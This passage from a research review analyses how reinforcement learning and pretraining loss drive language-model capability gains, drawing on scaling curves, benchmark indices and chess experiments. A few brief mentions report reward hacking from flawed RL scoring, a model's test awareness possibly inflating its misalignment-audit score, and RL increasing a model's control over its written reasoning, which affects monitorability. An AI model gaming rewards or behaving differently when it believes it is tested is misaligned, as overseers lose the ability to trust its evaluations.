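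Qu argues that whether RL creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do on a given task. If the model already produces complete solutions, RL amplifies them. If it has the separate skills but never combines them, or lacks some of them, developers first need to supply examples, easier tasks or partial rewards. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this with results on longer chains of string operations. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combinations brought the model to 40–48%, and RL then raised it to 50–61% with half as many training tokens.

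It is less clear that a model must master every skill separately beforehand. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, concluded that it must, because RL taught their model to combine facts stored in its weights with facts in its prompt only if the model had first mastered using each kind. But some of Qu's models learned the second operation only from 300 combined examples and scored close to zero when asked to perform it alone, and RL still raised their accuracy on whole sequences from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to predict RL's success any better than checking for complete solutions.

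Even very rare successes may be enough for RL to teach a task if training continues. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems that the base model never solved in many attempts. During RL, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. If the run had been stopped early, it would have looked as if RL could not teach the task.

### What changed inside a chess model

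Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could calculate how likely their model was to play each one before and after RL. The results help explain why RL barely raised pass@16 in their larger models.

On easy puzzles, RL mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability and the right move almost none. Training the model to imitate reasoning examples spread the probability over many moves, and 750 steps of RL then made the right move the most likely, although another wrong move kept substantial probability. Such mixed changes can raise average accuracy while leaving pass@16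 nearly flat.

The researchers also tested whether RL had only exaggerated the model's existing preferences. If it had, raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling would reproduce the change. With a power of 2, for example, a 60/40 preference becomes about 69/31. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the change, so the effect of RL varied greatly between positions. The promoted moves were not necessarily new, however, since even a move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 attempts about half the time.

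RL had less effect on the model's ability to look ahead. After RL, the model considered more and better moves at each point, but it did not search deeper. It still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### Selected, combined and new plans

RL can also change a model's planning by teaching it when to use methods it has learned from examples. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with relabeled numbers. It learned from examples to work forward from the starting number, which suits problems that ask for the result, and backward from the result, which suits problems that ask for the starting number. Before RL, the model chose between the methods at random and got about 80% of short problems right. RL on longer problems taught it to match the method to the problem, and accuracy rose to at least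 95%. Models that had seen only one method did not invent the other, and their accuracy leveled off at about 60% with forward reasoning and about 50% with backward reasoning.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that a model developed new methods during RL. They pretrained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew every rule it had seen. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol, and a length limit made the hardest problems impossible to solve one rule at a time. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by using shortcuts of its own. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a".

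A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then leveled off. It also used many more invalid shortcuts, because it copied any that appeared in its successes and learned nothing from its failures.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify step by step within the length limit, given 16 attempts at each. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. It also used one shortcut that its training had neither shown nor required. But the length limit made these problems hard, and with more room the original model could presumably have solved many of them step by step. The model learned a more efficient procedure through RL, which is a weaker achievement than learning to solve a kind of problem for which it lacked the component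 skills.

These results suggest that RL can base a model's planning on consequences while the individual steps still come from imitation. An agent that repairs programs might run tests, search files and write patches in ways it learned from people, but combine these steps in an order no programmer would use, because that order led to more passing tests. Pretraining still influences which orders RL can find. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of simplifying steps in the pretraining data the same but made them less likely to follow one another, RL largely failed to develop shortcuts. Text that shows people carrying out whole procedures may therefore prepare a model for RL better than text that only teaches the separate steps.

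The length of training also matters. The shortcuts in the symbol task became common only after about 5,000 iterations of RL and overtook the original rules at around 12,500. Until then, the model mostly got better at applying the rules it had learned by imitation.

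## What OpenAI's published curves say about returns to reinforcement learning

If RL develops new methods only late in training, it matters how much further companies can afford to push it. Most frontier developers keep their training curves secret, but OpenAI published two charts when it launched o1 in September 2024. They show the model's accuracy on AIME, the high school math contest, rising with the compute used for RL in one chart and with *inference compute*, the compute used for each answer, in the other. Ord compared the two slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale* (October 2025) and concluded that RL is an extremely expensive way to improve a model further.

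### Half the slope, the square of the compute

The horizontal axes of both charts are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord rounds RL's gain to half of inference's.

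On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

gain = slope × log₁₀(multiple of compute)

Gaining 60 points takes 100 times the inference compute, at 30 points per tenfold increase, but 10,000 times the RL compute, at 15 points per tenfold increase. At these slopes, the multiple of RL compute needed for any gain is the square of the multiple of inference compute needed. Increasing RL compute tenfold therefore helps about as much as increasing inference compute by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The RL estimate is sensitive to rounding, since a slope of 16.5 points instead of 15 would give about 4,300 times the compute instead of 10,000.

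Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match one step in OpenAI's GPT series. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Based on Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis from Epoch AI, Ord assumes that about 1,000 times as much inference compute gives the same improvement as 100 times as much training compute. By Ord's estimate, RL compute would have to grow by the square of 1,000, or a millionfold, to give that improvement.

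Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 raises RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, which adds only 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the next multiplies it by about nine. Ord estimates that RL had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. To repeat that growth from the level of Grok 4, xAI would need a million data centers the size of its 200,000-chip one.

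### Checking the slope against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI published a longer curve, on another version of AIME, when it launched o3 in April 2025. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training, three for o1 and one for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to Ord's rule. But most of the curve comes from o1's training, so it partly repeats the first chart, and only the last tenfold increase tests whether the trend continued in a newer model.

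Ord also compared how many tokens the models needed to reach a given score. On OpenAI's charts, o3 needed about a third as many as o1, which is what the rule predicts for ten times as much RL. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many as o3 on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ord notes that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. New data and better algorithms could also have caused part of the reduction in tokens for either model.

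The training chart also doesn't show how long the model's answers were at each point. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of its rise from 33% to 66% came from more inference compute, and the return to RL at a fixed answer length was even lower than Ord estimated. OpenAI (2025) describes pushing "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" for o3, and reports that o3 also outperformed o1 at equal cost and speed.

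Attempts that get longer during training may also help explain why the slope is so low. They flatten the line, which the small amount of information in each reward doesn't do by itself. Suppose attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. The total number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If each tenfold increase in steps adds the same number of points, the slope against compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping attempts short, but agents that work for hours need long ones.

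### How far the slope can be trusted

Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, that Ord's observation is interesting but the data are thin, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few points. The November 2025 version of Ord's argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, had already partly answered the complaint about the axes. It reproduces a copy of the o1 charts with relative numbers on them, which confirms that both cover a factor of 100 in compute. Because the numbers are relative, they don't show how much compute OpenAI used, and the charts still contain few points.

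Epoch AI also objects that OpenAI has probably found better RL methods and built more varied tasks since 2024, when RL was a small part of training costs and OpenAI had little reason to optimize it. In the ScaleRL experiments, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's algorithm on comparable tests. But those experiments used much less compute than o1, as Epoch AI acknowledges. OpenAI may also have already had a better method than DeepSeek's, so the experiments don't establish that anyone can double o1's slope.

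Still, even a moderate improvement in slope would greatly change Ord's estimates, because the slope determines an exponent. This table applies the formula to several slopes, keeping Ord's figures for inference.

| Points per tenfold increase in RL | RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% | RL compute needed for a GPT-sized step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (Ord's rounded value) | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
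| 16.5 (from 33% to 66%) | 4,300 times | 280,000 times |
| 22.5 (half again as steep) | 460 times | 10,000 times |
| 30 (twice as steep) | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The estimate is just as sensitive to the conversion from pretraining to inference. If a GPT-sized step were equivalent to 300 times as much inference compute instead of 1,000 times, Ord's slope would give 90,000 times as much RL instead of a million. A method that only cut the RL compute needed at every level by a factor of ten would reduce the total tenfold once, without changing the slope.

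The slope for inference varies too. Ord found the rise from 20% to 80% per hundredfold increase in inference compute in several models and tests, including ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but acknowledges that some combinations of model and test level off early or improve more slowly. The two-to-one ratio therefore applies to a particular test and family of models. o1, o3 and GPT-5 also seem to have shared a base model. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining improved faster during RL, so a lab that keeps improving its base models may get a steeper RL slope than OpenAI did with a single base model.

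AIME is also unusually well suited to RL, since a program can check every answer. Ord knew of no training curve from OpenAI for any other benchmark. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 reached a rating of 2724 on the contest site Codeforces. o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for programming and a selection strategy designed by people, had reached 2214. For problems whose answers are hard to verify, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and compare its output with that of its faster solution. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant 510 points ahead should win about 95% of the time. The gain is large, but the comparison doesn't specify the RL compute for each model or hold answer length fixed, so it can't be used to calculate how steeply performance rises with RL compute.

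Later published curves mostly come from smaller models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, found that fitted curves predicted math scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, with larger errors for programming and planning. Ord's millionfold estimate extends a trend across six tenfold increases, but the longest curve behind it covers only four. A slope of about 15 points fairly describes how o1 and o3 improved at AIME. The estimate for a GPT-sized step depends on too many uncertain conversions to support a forecast, though it illustrates how quickly the required compute grows if the slope stays low.

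### Gains at a fixed answer length

Separate evidence from two Anthropic models supports Ord's claim that RL improves performance mainly through longer reasoning. The models are Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users often call Sonnet 3.6. Sonnet 3.7 can reason at length before answering, and Ord assumes that Anthropic made it by applying RL to the earlier model.

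In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the effects by plotting Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and drawing a line through them. Extending the line to the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used estimates what Sonnet 3.7 would score with answers of that length. The gap between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

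| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain through longer reasoning | Share through longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from high school competitions, the longest reasoning took about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's answers. On GPQA Diamond it took more than ten times as many.

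The exact shares are uncertain. Sonnet 3.6 scored near 0% on Mock AIME, where a straight line can't be right, though Ord still attributed the larger share to longer reasoning when using S-shaped curves. Anthropic may also have improved the base model between the two releases, in which case RL contributed even less to the gain at fixed length. The analysis covers only one pair of models from one company, after one early round of RL.

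The scores came from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who divided the gain between training and longer reasoning differently from Ord. They estimated how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would need to match one with it. The estimate was about nine times for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and around ten times for Sonnet 3.7, with a plausible range from one to 100. About half of Sonnet 3.7's gain appeared even with extended reasoning switched off, so Ho and Berg attributed that half to training. But in that mode the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from longer reasoning, which explains part of the difference. The two analyses also use different units. Ord measures gains in percentage points, while Ho and Berg use multiples of compute.

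Neither split shows how much of the improvement would have happened without RL. A base model given 30 times as many tokens would not have gained 28 points on MATH, because it hadn't learned to use the space to check its work and try other approaches. Ord recognizes this and describes RL as having "unlocked" the use of longer reasoning. The 82% is therefore the share of the improvement that requires extra tokens for every answer, and that share also depends on RL.

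Epoch AI largely agrees with Ord on this point. RL lets models complete tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, but largely by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, including tool calls. It does not seem to make models reason noticeably more within each token. Even when RL made a model more concise, as when Anthropic shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the model still reasoned in writing.

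### What longer reasoning costs

A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord argues that if each improvement requires much longer answers, the expense grows with the number of users, so a company can't spread it over more sales. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. Newer chips cost less per operation, better software produces tokens more cheaply, and small models can learn by imitating the reasoning of large ones.

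In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million, roughly a ninth as many. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only by a factor of about three. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of about five over a full year.

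Under Ord's rule, using 8.6 times fewer tokens for the same score would require about 74 times as much RL. OpenAI may have increased RL that much between the two models, but the higher token price suggests that GPT-5.2 is a larger model, and a larger model can do more with each token. The example is therefore better evidence that costs are falling than that RL is the cause. Epoch AI says benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in costs, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

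Falling prices mainly help people who want older capabilities. Ord's figures imply that a GPT-sized improvement requires 1,000 times as much inference compute. If prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, it would take three to a little over four years to offset the added cost. Anyone who wants the improvement immediately has to pay the full amount. Ord is therefore right that frontier models become more expensive to use if progress depends on longer reasoning, but each ability stays expensive for only a few years.

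A higher cost can also be worthwhile if the task is larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes comparing the cost of a model's work with what a person would charge for it. If an agent spends $5 on a job that a person would do for $50, and a newer agent spends $50 on a job that a person would do for $500, the newer agent uses ten times as much compute but still costs a tenth as much as a person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrates the idea with invented data, so this is a hypothesis. The charts for o1 and Sonnet don't test it because they use the same problems at every reasoning length, and on those problems longer reasoning did raise the cost per task.

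The link between RL and reasoning length may also be weakening. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some models now keep improving when given far more compute for a task than they used on any task in training. Older models mostly stopped improving near the limit they had trained with. If this ability grows, labs will be able to train on shorter attempts than their users want, which would make RL cheaper relative to its benefits. Users would still pay for the longer answers.

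### Reasoning without written steps

Ord concluded that AI companies might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, because pretraining had stalled and RL mostly made models think for longer. Research on how well models reason without writing supports half of this argument. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, because people can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write. They found that it improves with lower pretraining loss and some architecture changes. RL and training on model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

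This fits the small gains that Ord measured at a fixed answer length, and Epoch AI's remark that reasoning within a single pass through the network has been improving exponentially, apparently not because of RL. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower pretraining loss do better without written reasoning. These are mainly correlations between models, and developers often change a model's data, size and architecture at once, so the correlations don't rule out some contribution from RL.

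But Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, after stalling, began to fall much faster in early 2026. If lower loss lets a model do more reasoning per token, it will need fewer written steps to solve a given problem, and the same inference budget will go further. A lab facing Ord's low slope can therefore improve the base model to shorten its reasoning, then use RL to teach the better model to work through problems that are still too long to solve without writing out the steps.

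## Pretraining loss and capability scores of released models

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of many of their past models. Outsiders could then compare each model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, with its benchmark scores. OpenAI's first reasoning models scored far higher than GPT-4o although their pretraining loss had barely changed, which is some of the clearest public evidence of large gains from RL. But RL's share of progress can't be determined from these figures, because they omit one of the combinations of base model and RL needed to separate the two effects.

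### The two disclosures

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and 0.732 for a newer model that OpenAI had not released.

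Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these losses are averages of natural logarithms, so they are not in bits. A loss of L means that the probabilities the model gave to the true next tokens had a geometric mean of e^(−L), which is 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference compounds, so over a passage of 100 typical tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would give the actual text nearly nine billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

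Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025. They then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for Anthropic's newest internal model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company uses its own data and units. Only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared, not values such as Anthropic's 0.279 and OpenAI's 0.904.

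Kaplan measured capability with Anthropic's internal version (AECI) of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. AECI scores are similar to ECI scores for older models but higher for some recent ones. For example, Fable 5 scores 169.9 on the AECI and 162.5 on the ECI.

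| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | No |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | Yes |

### Two readings of the losses

Pachocki wants developers to track loss, and to base shared safety limits partly on it, because it summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmark scores. Developers can also measure it before RL begins. Pachocki links particular losses to particular achievements, noting that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But that model presumably also went through a lot of RL, which is especially effective in math, so the example doesn't establish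 that the lower loss led to those results.

Pachocki also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, so loss doesn't measure what a model gains from learning to reason at length. Kaplan uses the scores in the table to argue that a model with a low loss is likely to be capable, but a model with a higher loss can be just as capable after enough RL. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

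Kaplan adds that developers can change the loss without changing how good the model will be after RL. They can change how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Small differences in loss between base models may therefore be weak evidence of how good the models will be after RL.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Capability rose a lot over the same period, from an ECI score of 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2.

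But OpenAI's pretraining may have improved more in that period than its loss did. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer tokens makes each one harder to predict. A passage with a total surprisal of 225 has a loss of 0.90 when split into 250 tokens but 0.94 when split into 240, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. The new tokenizer affects comparisons with GPT-4 but not those among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which reportedly share a base model.

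OpenAI also launched GPT-4o as a faster and cheaper model than GPT-4 Turbo. Reaching the same loss at a lower cost is also progress in pretraining, and it makes long RL attempts cheaper. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. This description fits the evidence that RL makes rare successes common, though it leaves out the shortcuts some models developed during RL.

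Kaplan's last argument is that restricting pretraining but not RL is a safety risk. Anthropic post-trained four models in the same period and audited them for misaligned behavior with an automated test on which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Anthropic also uses thousands of RL environments, and a scoring flaw in just one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task.

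This is a direct claim about planning selected for its results, but the audit supports it only weakly because the comparison varied the base model, not the amount of RL. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its score.

### Dividing the gain between pretraining and RL

Kaplan's figures for OpenAI cover three of the four combinations needed to separate the effect of a better base model from the effect of RL for reasoning.

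| | Without RL for long reasoning | With RL for long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | Missing |

Starting from GPT-4o, RL for reasoning added 22 points at nearly the same loss, and a better base model added 10 points without that RL. Attributing 22/32, or 69%, of the progress to RL assumes that a model with both improvements, GPT-4.5's base model with o3's RL, would have scored exactly 159. OpenAI hasn't published a score for such a model.

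If the combined model had scored anything other than 159, RL's share would depend on which improvement we count first. Suppose it had scored 170, which is 43 points above GPT-4o. RL would account for 22 of those points if we count it first (the gap between GPT-4o and o3), but 33 if we count pretraining first (the gap between GPT-4.5 and the combined model).

| Score of the missing model | Total gain over GPT-4o | RL's share if counted first | RL's share if counted second |
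|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 28 | 79% | 64% |
| 159 | 32 | 69% | 69% |
| 170 | 43 | 51% | 77% |

This ambiguity can be very large when the effects of pretraining and RL multiply. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of tasks, and that better pretraining alone would double this to 20%, RL alone would triple it to 30%, and both together would raise it to 60%. RL accounts for 20 of the 50 points gained if we count it first and 40 if we count it second, so its share is either 40% or 80%. Measuring the gains in logarithms gives RL a 61% share in either order. However, the order makes no difference only if the effects multiply exactly, and logarithms measure the proportional gain rather than how many more tasks the model can solve.

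Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate versions of ECI for the two subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on math and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. If an index included more math problems, RL would probably account for more of OpenAI's measured gains from GPT-4o to o3, since math answers are easy to check.

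GPT-5.5, from April 2026, comes close to filling the gap in the table, because OpenAI had trained it to reason and Mowshowitz thinks its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. On ECI, GPT-4o scored 128.8, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and o3 scored 147.1. Adding GPT-4.5's 8.8-point lead over GPT-4o to o3's score gives a prediction of 155.9 for the missing model, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. But GPT-5.5 also benefited from a year of improvements in RL after o3, and GPT-5.2 had already reached 153.3 without a much lower loss than o3. Adding the same 8.8 points to GPT-5.2's score gives 162.1, which is more than GPT-5.5 achieved.

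At this level of detail, the scores show no sign that better pretraining and more RL strongly amplified each other, as they did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. But each score is uncertain by several points, and GPT-5.5 surely differed from GPT-4.5 in other ways.

### What else the 22 points include

Because o3 reasons at length and GPT-4o doesn't, the 22 points include the effect of longer answers. Ord's results for Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet suggest how large that effect could be. On three math and science tests, he attributes 63% to 92% of the gains between the two models to longer reasoning. If the same shares applied to the 7.6 AECI points between them, 3.7 Sonnet would be only 0.6 to 2.8 points better at a fixed answer length. This is only a rough guide, because AECI covers more than math and science.

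Most of the gain came with the first reasoning model, o1, which scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. o3 used about ten times o1's training compute and added only 6.5 points. If every further tenfold increase added 6.5 points, gaining 14 points a year would require multiplying RL compute by about 140 every year, which no company could keep up for long. Better methods, more varied tasks and better base models probably account for much of the progress after o3.

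For DeepSeek's models, both the base model and the training budget are known. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, built on the same base model, scored 139.7. The training that produced this 6.6-point gain cost about 5% as much as pretraining. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. Both gaps are less than half the gap of about 14 points between GPT-4o and o1 on the same index.

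### Improvement over time at the same loss

With enough models, it is possible to estimate the effect of loss statistically instead of searching for matched pairs. Ivanov did this with 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this kind:

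ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c is the yearly gain in score among models whose base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or 52% of the best open-weight models' total yearly gain of 13.3 points. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

RL accounts for only part of the 6.9 points, because release date reflects every improvement apart from loss, including longer reasoning and imitation of stronger models' outputs. The formula also assumes that a year of progress adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one, so it can't be used to test whether the effects of the two stages multiply. Fitting it to a single lab's models changed the result more than other checks did, although 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

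The closed models improved much faster at a constant loss when their developers first added long reasoning. Claude gained 10.5 AECI points from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet in eight months, or about 15 a year. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 in eleven months, or about 24 a year. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out this initial jump. Because a company can make that jump only once, Ivanov's lower figure may be a better guide to future progress.

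Anthropic's 2026 models show that post-training still matters now that loss is falling again. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 AECI points above Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an internal model from August had both a lower loss (0.238) and a lower score (175.8). By November, Anthropic's newest internal model had improved on both measures, with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3.

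### The fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Cotra and colleagues at METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speedup is roughly 4 to 10 times and that ECI did not speed up as much.

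Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, AECI rose much less than expected from the fall in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 AECI points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year. Loss fell by 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would have added 50 points even without any progress in RL, but AECI rose by only 27.4, from 149 to 176.4. Even if RL contributed none of that rise, each unit of lower loss came with only about half as much capability as it had for GPT-4.5.

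OpenAI's scores on the public index show only a modest change of pace. This table uses the standard version of each model.

| Period | Models compared | Pretraining loss | ECI gain | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025 | GPT-4o to o3 | Nearly constant | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| April to December 2025 | o3 to GPT-5.2 | Nearly constant | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Falling quickly | 7.8 | 13.5 |

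The scores of OpenAI's models rose fastest while it was adding long reasoning to an unchanged base model. The rate of improvement fell after o3, then increased by about 40% when pretraining loss began to fall. But each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the rates before and after that increase could easily be the same. If RL had continued to add about 10 points a year, better pretraining would have added only about 4 points a year.

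One explanation for the sudden fall in loss is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements together and use the computing power it had gained in the meantime. gw considers this the default explanation and criticizes METR for not including it.

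If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the earlier rate but about a quarter of the recent one. Anthropic's losses fit this explanation reasonably well. They fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. The rate rose between two and three times, much less than OpenAI's did, as we would expect if OpenAI had more delayed work to catch up on.

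AI systems might also have begun to speed up pretraining research, in which case the faster decline could continue. Anthropic has addressed this possibility for Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 AECI points above the trend of the company's earlier models. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and says it interviewed the people involved to confirm this. Outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic withheld the details. The claim also concerns the models available before Mythos Preview, so it doesn't rule out a larger contribution from AI later in 2026.

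Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of how the company measured loss. All of the test text is code, and developers have trained recent models on more code. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better even if it hasn't improved at predicting other text. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but doubts it.

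Ivanov's data partly address the objection about code. Among the open-weight models, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous documents were strongly correlated, and the main result hardly changed when Ivanov switched from one type of text to another. But these are not the models on OpenAI's curve, and Ivanov didn't test whether their loss suddenly began to fall faster. Anthropic's losses also only partly support OpenAI's curve, since heavier training on code could have affected both companies' losses. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing losses on ordinary prose for the same 13 models.

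### When capability began to rise faster

Capability scores include models released before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without long reasoning. Ivanov cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier. The simplest interpretation is that RL more than doubled the pace of progress.

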